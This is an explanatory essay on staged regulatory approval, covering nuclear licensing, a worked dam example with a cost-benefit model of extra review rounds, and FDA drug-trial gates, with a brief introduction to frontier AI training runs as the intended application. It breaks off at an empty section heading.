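# Staged government approval of high-stakes technology projects, and its use for frontier AI training runs

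## What staged approval is

In staged approval, a public authority permits a risky project in successive steps, each covering only part of the work. Governments use it for nuclear reactors, new medicines and large public works, where a mistake can kill people or waste billions and nobody can judge the whole project at the outset. Under a single permit, by contrast, the developer submits complete plans and one authority decides once whether to approve everything from the first excavation to daily operation.

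Nuclear regulators use both separate and combined licences. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes steps that run from siting and design through construction, commissioning and operation to decommissioning and the site's release from regulatory control. A regulator may require a separate authorisation for each step, split a step or merge several. Separate steps are usual, especially in countries planning their first installation. Countries that have already built several similar plants may offer a combined licence, which permits both construction and operation and can rely on a site and a standard design that the regulator approved earlier. Even a combined licence can require operators to stop at certain points, for example before loading the fuel.

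Approval is split into steps mainly because developers make commitments early in a project, before much of the relevant knowledge is available. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, applies this reasoning to construction. Inspectors may control construction work even when it poses no immediate radiological hazard, because it can rule out safer options long before any fuel reaches the site. Once concrete has set, for example, the cost of removing it becomes a reason to accept a flaw. The drawback of staged approval is that a developer spends money on one step without knowing whether the next will be permitted. The IAEA accepts that merging authorisations can make the process more predictable for applicants.

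### One dam under review

Suppose a company wants to dam a river to generate electricity. The energy ministry splits its approval into three decisions. It rules first on the valley and the outline design, then on construction, and finally on filling the reservoir. Each decision is a gate, a planned point at which the ministry allows the next step, refuses it or sends the plans back. For each gate, the company prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company passes the first gate and may then only draw up detailed plans.

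Sizewell C, a nuclear power station planned for the east coast of England, also needed approval in stages. The regulator turned down the company's application for a site licence in 2022 because of unsettled questions about the shareholders' agreement and land ownership, and granted the licence after the company had resolved them. According to The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence*, the licence did not allow nuclear construction to start, and the company had to seek further permission for that and for each key stage afterwards.

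Once the ministry opens the dam's second gate, construction begins, but the permit bars the company from pouring the foundations until an inspector has examined the exposed rock. This is a hold point, which ONR defines as a point "beyond which the licensee shall not proceed until released by ONR". Unlike a gate, which separates two phases of a project, a hold point interrupts work that already has permission. At Hinkley Point C, a twin-reactor station under construction in Somerset, the company had held its site licence since 2012 when the regulator told it, in December 2016, to seek agreement before starting on the first unit's pumping station, as ONR's *Commencement of Construction of the Pumping Station at Hinkley Point C* records. In November 2021 the site reached another hold point, before the bulk installation of mechanical and electrical equipment. Nuclear Engineering International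 reported that the company needed no new licence for that phase but did have to present evidence to the regulator.

A supplementary review is a further review of a project that has already been reviewed, made because the project or the information about it has changed. For example, a ministry might reopen a dam's safety assessment if a flood in the third year of construction is larger than any in the records engineers used to size the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water safely past the dam. The IAEA's list of reasons for a nuclear regulator to consider a supplementary review includes experience at similar plants, new research, modifications to the installation, new regulations and changes in site conditions, such as those due to climate change. The regulator may then halt the work, and should let it continue only when the operator has demonstrated safety to the regulator's satisfaction.

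While the engineers are recalculating, the government of a province upstream refuses to consent to the flooding of its farmland. The law requires its consent, so the dam cannot go ahead even if the ministry approves it. The province has a veto, which is the power of one body to stop a project that others have approved or could approve. There are more vetoes when a state divides authority among several bodies. In some countries, different authorities issue different authorisations for the same nuclear installation, and each can block the installation by withholding an authorisation it requires.

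The company returns with a lower wall, which spares the farmland, and a wider spillway. A redesign is any change that a reviewer demands or that the applicant makes in order to pass. It may or may not improve the project. The wider spillway makes the dam safer. The lower wall protects the farmers but reduces the dam's electricity output for decades, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the dam is now better. Redesign can also lead to more review. Some nuclear regulators freeze a reactor's basic design once they receive it, and the applicant then needs their review and approval for any change to it, even an improvement.

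Opponents now ask the ministry to reconsider the choice of valley, which it settled at the first gate. Their chances depend on finality, which is how strictly decided questions stay closed. The IAEA notes that under some national frameworks, applicants must resolve safety and environmental issues before they receive a site or design licence, and the regulator should then treat the resolution as final. Strong finality protects a developer from arguing the same point every few years, but it also makes old mistakes harder to correct.

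Officials can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a project that should have been stopped or changed. The ministry would have made one if it had ignored the flood and let the company fill the reservoir behind the narrow spillway. The province's refusal would have been a false rejection if it had ended a dam project worth building. Another round of review gives officials another chance to catch a false approval. If that round can only stop a project and never rescue one, it also gives them another chance to make a false rejection.

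### Planned stages and unplanned rounds

The company's schedule included the three gates and the foundation inspection from the beginning, but not the flood review. This difference matters a good deal for cost, because a developer can arrange other work around a stop it expects. ONR encourages companies to plan this way. A company can identify its likely hold points in advance and set them out in a strategy document or diagram. Inspectors typically advise it to allow three months for a permission, and it should time its submissions so that the regulator's decisions stay off the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole project finishes.

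An unplanned round of review begins when crews are already on site and loans are accruing interest, and nobody can say how long it will last. A court ruling, a change of government, a new regulation or a flood can cause one. The line between planned and unplanned review is not perfectly sharp, since a rule may state in advance what kind of event will reopen a review without fixing the date. Still, a finding that planned stages work well in a field is weak evidence that repeated unplanned review would work well there, and vice versa.

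### Whose time a review takes

People who complain that a permit "took four years" may be counting different things, including the regulator's assessment and the applicant's time answering questions. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counts these two separately. According to its guide *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, EMA's experts have up to 210 "active" days to assess a new medicine. The agency stops the clock once or twice while the company answers questions, usually for three months the first time and one month the second, so the whole assessment takes around a year. Companies often want more time to answer. In 2022 the average clock-stop time exceeded the average assessment time, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. Hiring more reviewers would do little to shorten the clock stops, but asking better or fewer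 questions might.

The third quantity is the total delay, meaning how much later the project opens than it would have without the review. Adding the reviewer's time to the applicant's does not give this figure. Suppose the ministry spends four months on the flood review and the dam company spends eight months answering. If the company can build the powerhouse in the meantime, the dam may open only a few months late. If the twelve months make the company miss the one dry season when it can work in the riverbed, the delay may be two years.

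Official statistics seldom capture the third quantity. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees environmental reviews by US federal agencies, publishes the best-known figures on how long these reviews take. CEQ (2020) warned that its timelines do not always represent continuous activity, that delays may be due to the agency, the applicant, Congress, a state or public controversy, and that it had not adjusted for any of this. CEQ (2025) also stops counting at the final environmental statement, whereas its earlier figures ran to the agency's formal decision. Much waiting happens outside the review. Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that about 60 percent of the projects in its sample completed the formal process within two years, but that developers faced other significant delays between the first step and the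 start of operation.

### The question, and why simple comparisons mislead

For all these devices, the question is whether further rounds of review improve the project or the decision compared with one competent review, and whether any improvement justifies the delay. The baseline is one review because hardly anyone proposes to build reactors with none. That review must be competent, or we would credit the second round with work that the first should have done. Some of the benefit may also not appear in the file, since an applicant who expects a second review may prepare more carefully for the first.

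Comparing the outcomes of projects that received more and less review does not show whether review helps, because of a selection problem. Regulators do not assign review at random. The IAEA wants the number of authorisations for an installation to depend on its risks, and licensing to take account of how complex and well-proven the technology is. ONR tells its inspectors to give the most attention to the activities with the highest hazard or the weakest control of risk. Contested projects also attract lawsuits and hearings. Heavily reviewed projects were therefore more dangerous, more difficult or less popular before anyone reviewed them.

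Comparing the failure rates of projects that had one review with those that had two can be badly misleading. In an invented example, a ministry reviews dams in difficult valleys twice and dams in easy valleys once. Of every hundred dams in difficult valleys, four would fail within fifty years after a single review, and the second review cuts this to two. Of every hundred dams in easy valleys, one fails. The dams with two reviews therefore fail twice as often as the dams with one, even though the second review halved the failures wherever the ministry used it.

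Data on delay can mislead in the same way. *A hazard analysis of federal permitting under the national environmental policy act* statistically modeled how quickly US environmental reviews are completed. It found slower permitting for projects with major construction and for projects on the federal permitting dashboard, a public tracking site that the government set up to coordinate and speed up reviews of large or complex infrastructure. The second result more likely reflects the difficulty of the projects on the dashboard than any delay caused by the dashboard itself.

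Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, point out that scholars of US environmental review have written almost exclusively about full environmental impact statements, which make up about 1 percent of an estimated 50,000 decisions a year. Little is known about how long the rest take. Projects that developers abandon halfway are even harder to study. False rejections are therefore much less visible than false approvals, because a dam that bursts prompts an inquiry, while the only trace of a sound dam that was never built is its file. Better evidence comes from tracing what a particular round of review changed in a project, or from comparing similar projects before and after a change in the rules.

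### What a frontier training run is

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write text and code, answer questions and use software tools to carry out tasks. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes examples. A training run is the computation that produces these weights or adjusts them further.

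Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase. The model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in several ways. The most important here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on many problems without a human marker. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a question.

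During any of these phases, the company can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers can test a checkpoint, return to it if something goes wrong, or start a different line of training from it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release, for example by programmers working on the company's code. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either through the company's servers, where the company can still restrict or withdraw it, or as downloadable weights, which nobody can take back.

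Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. "FLOP per second" is a rate, and it measures the speed of the hardware.

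The phases of AI development are less sequential than the stages of building a dam. Developers overlap and repeat them, typically alternating between further training and tests until a model meets their specifications, and they may keep updating it after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, especially models kept inside the company.

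## When another round of review is worth the delay

A small model can compare, on one scale, the benefit of another round of review with the delay and false rejections it causes. In the model, a project is either flawed or sound, and it goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it.

### A model of one more round

Suppose officials put the probability that a proposed dam has a serious flaw at q. A flawed dam that goes ahead causes a loss L. A review catches a flaw with probability d, so its expected gain is q·d·L. It also takes t months, at a cost of D per month. Finally, it wrongly rejects a sound dam, worth V, with probability f. Since the dam is sound with probability 1 − q, these false rejections cost (1 − q)·f·V on average. The round pays if

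q·d·L > D·t + (1 − q)·f·V

In an invented example, with money in millions of dollars, one dam in ten is flawed (q = 0.10), and a flawed dam that goes ahead costs 200. The review catches half of all flaws and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound dams, each worth 60. It takes six months, and each month of delay costs 1. The expected gain per dam is 0.10 × 0.5 × 200 = 10. The expected cost is 6 for the delay plus 0.90 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7 for false rejections, for a total of 8.7. The review is worth doing by a margin of 1.3, but it would not be if it took longer than 7.3 months.

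Now suppose the dam passes, and someone proposes a second review, as good as the first and independent of it. The pass is evidence that the dam is sound. Of 1,000 such dams, 100 are flawed, and the first review passes 50 of these along with 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 50 of the 905 dams that pass are flawed, and q has fallen to about 0.055. With fewer flaws left to find, the second review gains about 5.5 million dollars per dam and costs about 8.8 million, for a net loss of 3.3 million.

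With these figures, another round is worth the delay only when q is above about 0.087. Each time the project passes a review, q falls, so repeating the review cannot raise q back above that threshold. New information can, even if it is only modest evidence of a flaw. Evidence about 1.6 times as likely to appear if the dam is flawed as if it is sound would raise q from 0.055 to 0.087. If a record flood during construction raised q to 0.15, a supplementary review would gain 15 and cost less than 9.

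The length of the delay matters just as much. Even without new information, the second review would be worthwhile if it delayed the dam by less than about 2.7 months. A review planned to take six months may delay the dam by less than that if other work continues during it.

### What the model leaves out

Real projects vary in quality by degrees. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how organisations combine their members' judgements, describes a reviewer by a "screening function", which gives the probability of acceptance at each level of project quality. A typical reviewer is more likely to accept better projects, so mistakes are most common near the borderline, where they also tend to do the least harm. The model's fixed values of d and f average over these differences in quality.

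The model also assumes that a reviewer can only pass or stop a project, which understates the value of review. Suppose a reviewer can instead demand a redesign costing 10. Each flaw the reviewer catches then avoids a loss of 200 and preserves a dam worth 60, for a net gain of 250. A false alarm wastes 10 rather than 60. The second review then gains about 6.9 and costs about 6.5, so it is now worth doing. This result assumes that the redesign works and adds no further delay, which is optimistic.

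The model makes several other simplifications that matter less for the arithmetic but could matter in practice. It leaves out reviewers' salaries and treats every month of delay as equally costly. It also ignores how developers respond to review. A second review may encourage developers to prepare more carefully, which would lower q, but those who expect several reviews may instead leave the checking to the reviewers.

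### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The example generously assumed that the second review was independent of the first, so it had an even chance of catching a flaw the first had missed. Suppose instead that half of all serious flaws concern water and half concern rock, and that both reviewers are hydrologists who find every water flaw and no rock flaws. Each still catches half of all flaws, but every flaw that survives the first review concerns rock, so the second hydrologist finds none of them. The second review then has no benefit, and it costs about 8.8 if it wrongly rejects more dams, or 6 if the two hydrologists would wrongly reject the same ones.

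A geologist who finds every flaw in the rock would gain about 11 from the same dams, at a cost of 8.8. Such a specialist would need to catch about 80 percent of the flaws the first reviewer missed to break even. Before adding a second reviewer, a government should therefore ask what that reviewer can see that the first could not. A reviewer from a separate agency may still see nothing new, since both agencies may rely on the applicant's data or on the same computer model of the river.

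Reviewers may also agree more often on flawed projects than on sound ones, or the reverse. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines this problem for organisations whose members are AI systems. For a government, the worst combination is two agencies that miss the same flaws but raise different false alarms, because the second agency then adds false rejections without preventing any false approvals.

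### When the loss is very large

If a flawed dam would cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, because a city lies below it, a round of review is worth the delay whenever q is above about 0.009. Successive independent reviews would lower q from 0.10 to about 0.055, 0.030, 0.016 and then 0.008, so four rounds are worth the delay but a fifth is not. A tenfold increase in the loss justifies only four times as many rounds, because each round removes roughly half of the remaining risk.

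The larger loss also makes refusing this dam better than building it without review, since the expected value of building it unreviewed is 0.90 × 60 − 0.10 × 2,000 = −146. Four rounds of review raise the expected value to about 10, after subtracting the cost of delay, but they take two years and reject nearly one in five sound dams. Whether that is too much review depends partly on whether the alternative is an unreviewed dam or no dam.

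If the loss L is so large that officials treat it as infinite, then under the formula another round is always worth the delay, however small q has become. The project would never be built, so it would be more honest to refuse it at the outset. A developer might also reduce L directly, for example by building a smaller reservoir or moving people out of the flood path.

### Requiring several bodies to agree

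The same arithmetic applies when a project needs the consent of several bodies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging fallible decision-makers. In a hierarchy, a project must pass every level, while in a polyarchy it goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it, as when an inventor can approach several investors in turn. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees that require a chosen number of votes.

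If each body approves a project with probability p, independently of the others, a hierarchy of n bodies approves it with probability pⁿ. A polyarchy approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the dam example, p is 0.5 for a flawed dam and 0.95 for a sound one. Of 1,000 proposed dams, 100 of them flawed, the different rules would produce these mistakes:

| Rule | False approvals (of 100 flawed dams) | False rejections (of 900 sound dams) |
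|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 50 | 45 |
| Two bodies, both must approve | 25 | 88 |
| Four bodies, all must approve | 6 | 167 |
| Two bodies, either may approve | 75 | 2 |
| Four bodies, any one may approve | 94 | 0 |
| Four bodies, at least three must approve | 31 | 13 |

Adding a second body with a veto prevents 25 false approvals, which would have caused a loss of 5,000, and adds about 43 false rejections, which cause a loss of about 2,600. Going from two vetoes to four prevents about 19 more false approvals, avoiding a loss of 3,750, but the extra false rejections cause a loss of about 4,750. At a loss of 200 per flawed dam, the third and fourth bodies together do more harm than good even if their reviews take no time.

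If three of the four bodies must approve, both kinds of mistake are rarer than with a single body, because the decision draws on several opinions and one mistaken reviewer can't block a sound dam. Requiring all four to approve cuts false approvals further, from 31 to 6, but produces about thirteen times as many false rejections. It is the better rule if the loss from a flawed dam is large enough.

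Reviewing in sequence saves effort because later bodies never see the projects that earlier ones rejected. With the figures above, though, four bodies in sequence carry out about 3.5 reviews per dam, compared with 4 if they all work at once, and a dam that passes waits 24 months instead of six. The second dam review, which lost money when it followed the first, would be profitable if the two took place at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz note that hierarchies have the largest cost of delay of the arrangements they compare. They also find that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when the projects it receives are better or each evaluation costs more.

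These results assume that the bodies want the same thing and disagree only because their judgement is fallible. But a province that refuses to let its farmland be flooded may have judged the dam correctly and vetoed it to protect its own interests. Counting that veto as a false rejection sides with the people who want the electricity. Real vetoes often involve both fallible judgement and conflicting interests.

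### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Information about a dam sometimes arrives with time, not only through review, and waiting for it has its own value if the decision to build cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity and justify restricting it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the argument with two periods and an irreversible development.

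Suppose a dam built now earns 10 over its first few years. After that, it brings a further gain of 100 with probability 0.7, or a loss of 60 with probability 0.3 because the flooded valley turns out to have held a valuable species. Biologists will know which by the end of those first few years. Building now is worth 10 + 70 − 18 = 62 on average. An official who waits for the biologists will build only if the news is good, and so can expect 70, which is 8 more than building now. An official who forgets about the biologists will value building later at only 70 − 18 = 52, and so will build now.

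The forgetful official needed to make a correction of 18, the difference between 70 and 52, which Fisher and Hanemann call the quasi-option value. In their model it is never negative, although the net benefit of waiting can be. The later gain of 100 doesn't affect the choice, because the government can still collect it after waiting. The government should wait if the income it loses by waiting is less than the expected loss it avoids, and here it gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 18. If the dam earned 25 in its first years, the government should build at once, even though the decision is irreversible.

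Waiting helps only if someone will learn something in the meantime, as OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. An approval gate just before an irreversible step, such as filling a reservoir, is therefore worth more when survey or test results are due before the gate.

Sometimes only the project itself can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. This strengthens the case for some development, though a small amount is often enough. By contrast, researchers can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Staged approval suits the oil case well because a government can permit the wells and decide on full production later. It works less well when the first step that provides information is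 also the irreversible one.

Both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) groups sunk investments with global warming and damage to ecosystems, because money spent on a specialised plant cannot be recovered either. The OECD chapter describes this problem in climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending on controls that may prove unnecessary but lets the damage grow if warming is real. Irreversibility alone therefore does not show whether a government should act or wait.

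Evidence on the size of these effects is limited. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value respondents placed on the chance to learn for another year was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

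### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for information helps only if the government can still act on it. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, questioned this in 1980, in an argument quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that when a technology is new and society could control it, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

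We can add the dilemma to the model by multiplying the gain from a review by the share of the loss that officials can still prevent. Suppose an early review of the dam catches 20 percent of flaws and all of the loss is still preventable. The gain is 0.10 × 0.2 × 200 = 4. A late review catches 80 percent of flaws, but by then only a quarter of the loss is preventable, so it also gains 4. A review midway that catches half of the flaws while 90 percent of the loss is preventable gains 9. If each review costs 8.7, as before, only the midway review is worth its cost. These numbers are invented, and for some technologies there may be no good time for a midway review, because the harms may become visible only after everyone depends on the technology.

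Collingridge thought control was still possible. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open, making a technology less sensitive to error and managing its entrenchment. He favoured systems of many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure, because a society can change course more easily with small units. In the model's terms, these measures keep more of the loss preventable until late, when reviewers know more. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power that the dilemma rests on, and questions whether they still hold given how science and industry now work.

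Outcomes since 1980 have been better than the starkest version of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A regulator can measure a new engine's exhaust without understanding the engine in detail. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up, but the controls did eventually catch up. The article adds that nature must be able to withstand the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage while regulation lags.

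The paper explains the record of nuclear power differently. Severe reactor accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so regulators cannot easily learn about them from experience. Accidents are easier to control, because technically competent organisations run a fairly small number of plants and engineers can build in several layers of protection. People can therefore be poor at predicting accidents but good at preventing or containing them. Collingridge's argument is thus a poor general reason either to review every technology early or to give up on reviewing it late.

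### When delay kills and the numbers are unknown

In the model, each month of delay costs 1 million dollars. People may also die while a new medicine or a cleaner power station is delayed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004, before tighter controls. For the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, it gives roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 from later cancers.

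Suppose a new reactor would replace one-thousandth of American coal generation and so prevent one-thousandth of the annual deaths from coal, at the 2010 rate. A six-month delay would then cause between six and seven deaths, even if the review found nothing wrong. This is a reason to count those deaths in D, and to count them again in V if the reviewer might reject a sound plant. The review may still be justified, since it may prevent more deaths than the delay would cause. The calculation fails if the reactor would not displace coal or would have opened late anyway.

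A harder objection is that officials seldom know q or L, and the conclusions are sensitive to both. With the original figures, the first review is worthwhile if L is above 174 and the second only if L is above about 320. An official who knows only that the loss from a failure would be between 100 and 500 cannot tell whether to order two reviews, one or none. Rare catastrophes make this worse. A 5 percent chance that the loss would be 5,000 instead of 200 raises the average loss to 440, which is enough to justify a second review when a loss of 200 was not. The case for the second review then depends entirely on the 5 percent estimate, which may be little more than a guess.

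Pressure can also distort these guesses. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that people overexploit fisheries and similar resources because political forces favour optimistic answers whenever the sustainable catch is uncertain. Opponents of a project have the opposite incentive, and a frightening enough scenario will justify almost any number of reviews. The model cannot settle such a dispute, but it can show what each side has to believe. Someone who wants a second review of the dam, on the original figures, must think that the chance of a flaw is still above 8.7 percent after the dam passes the first review, that a failure would cost more than 320 million dollars, or that the new reviewer can find most of what the first one missed. Evidence can count for or against each of these claims, even when nobody knows the exact number.

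## Step-by-step approval in drug trials and Norwegian public works

Few governments keep records good enough to test whether gates like those of the invented dam are worthwhile. Two of the better records come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and from Norway, where outside consultants have reviewed the state's largest building projects since 2000. Each gate in drug approval follows a new experiment on people, while the Norwegian consultants mostly check existing plans and cost estimates.

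### How a drug reaches the market

A company that has tested a drug in the laboratory and in animals must apply to the FDA before giving it to people. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. The FDA can also impose a hold on a trial under way, for example after an unexplained death, and lifts it once the company has dealt with the problem. A first trial can therefore begin without the FDA's explicit approval, whereas a new drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. The difference makes sense because a first trial puts a few dozen volunteers at risk, while a marketed drug may reach millions of patients.

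| Step | Who takes the drug | What the step teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Typically 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate and how the body processes the drug |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work against the disease, and at what dose |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | How much it helps compared with a placebo or an existing treatment, and its less common side effects |
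| Sale | Anyone with a prescription | Rare harms and harms that take years to appear |

The number of people in a trial limits what researchers can learn from it. If a drug seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial of 50 people has about a 5 percent chance of producing even one case. With 300 people the chance is 26 percent, and with 3,000 it is 95 percent. A company could learn about such a harm sooner by starting with 3,000 people, but it would expose all of them to a drug it knew almost nothing about.

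Drug companies decide whether to move from one trial phase to the next. The FDA meets them to discuss their plans and can put the next trial on hold, but it does not formally approve each move. Most drug projects that are stopped are therefore stopped by the company, because it does not expect the drug to win final approval or to make money if it does.

### How many candidates survive

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used records of more than 21,000 compounds in trials between 2000 and 2015. It counted each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme. The table compares its results for industry-run programmes with those of an earlier industry count.

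| Share of programmes that advance | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Industry count, 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 58.3% | 30.7% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 9.6% |

The large gap at phase 2 may be mostly due to method. When Wong and colleagues had records of a drug in phases 1 and 3 but not in phase 2, they assumed it had passed phase 2. When they counted only the transitions they could observe, their phase 2 rate was 38.2 percent, much closer to the industry figure. The first three rates in their column do not multiply to 13.8 percent because a programme still in phase 3 when the data ended counts as a success in the first two phases but is left out of the overall figure.

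In the industry count, about 37 of every 100 candidates stop at phase 1 and another 44 at phase 2, so only 19 reach the large trials. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* notes that phase 2 had the lowest success rate in every disease area. A well-placed gate should produce this pattern, since most failures come before thousands of patients have taken the drug. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, because drugs dropped when a company runs out of money or a rival gets ahead are counted the same way as drugs that failed.

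Repeated reviews of the dam soon stopped being worthwhile because each one left fewer flaws for the next reviewer to find. This is less of a problem in drug trials, because each phase is a larger experiment that can reveal flaws the previous one was too small to detect.

### What happens to refused applications

After phase 3, the company submits a marketing application. The FDA first checks whether it is complete enough to review. According to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, the agency turned away 6.2 percent of 1,180 new drug applications at this point. A full review ends either in approval or in a refusal, called a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies. The company may then fix the problems and apply again.

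*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 drugs with active ingredients new to the US market, first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. By mid-2013, companies had resubmitted 87 of the other 151, and the FDA had approved 71 of these, 55 at the second attempt. The median wait between the first refusal and approval was 435 days, and the longest was six and a half years.

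For most of the delayed drugs, the second round addressed a deficiency in safety or efficacy. Only 23 of the 151 refused drugs had satisfactory evidence of both and failed on manufacturing quality or labelling alone. Even if all 23 later won approval, at least 48 of the 71 delayed drugs must have had such a deficiency at first. In 24 of the 151 cases, the company had not established the right dose. In 20, it had chosen an unsuitable endpoint, the outcome used to judge a drug in a trial, for example by measuring patients too early to see the full effect.

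Companies overcame doubts about safety more often than doubts about benefit. Of the 80 drugs with a safety deficiency, 37 later won approval, compared with 28 of the 89 with an efficacy deficiency (some drugs had both). In 11 cases, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and none of these drugs won approval during the study period. Some of these differences in deaths may have been due to chance, but the 11 cases are the clearest sign in the data that the gate prevented false approvals.

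Nearly a quarter of the drugs in the sample were eventually approved but reached patients late, typically by more than a year. Some of those patients will have received a better-dosed drug than the one the company first proposed, and others the same drug with better evidence behind it. Sacks and colleagues do not separate the two, but they consider several of the deficiencies potentially preventable, including poor choices of dose and endpoint. Earlier agreement on these points might have avoided much of the delay without lowering the standard for approval.

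When a drug's benefit is already known, regulators refuse applications for different reasons. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* examined 260 applications for HIV drugs intended for poorer countries, many of them generic versions of established medicines. Ninety-five received at least one refusal letter, and one received six. Manufacturing and chemistry made up 44 percent of the reasons, followed by labelling and factory inspections. Badly made tablets can harm patients too, but a regulator could find many of these faults by inspecting factories before the final approval decision.

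Europe has a similar problem with late discovery. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examined 47 applications that failed between 2021 and 2025 and found that the most consistent weakness was poor trial design combined with inadequate proof of benefit. These applications took far longer than the official timetable, mainly because of long pauses in the review, known as clock stops. The paper recommends that regulators identify major deficiencies before these pauses begin.

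### Do deadlines make reviewers careless?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund FDA reviews, and the agency has committed to deadlines for acting on applications. In the earlier model, a deadline shortens the delay, t, but may also lower d, the chance of catching a flaw. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that deadlines were lowering d. They looked for serious safety problems after approval, comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

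The FDA could not reproduce the numbers and sent the journal a letter disputing them, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted mistakes but argued that the agency's own records also contained errors. His corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, compared with 5 percent of the 226 other drugs.

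The threefold difference is uncertain because the percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent. The dispute was partly about which drugs belonged in which group. An FDA official said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, while in Carpenter's corrected data fewer than three in ten were in that group.

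Even with perfect dates, the selection problem would remain. A drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. It may also be more likely to cause harm later, however carefully the reviewers work. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar objection in *Time Enough for Safety* to a 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and three colleagues. They argued that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. Carpenter's results are a reason to watch what happens near deadlines, but they are not robust enough to show how much harm deadlines cause.

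### Faster reviews in 2025 and a retreat in 2026

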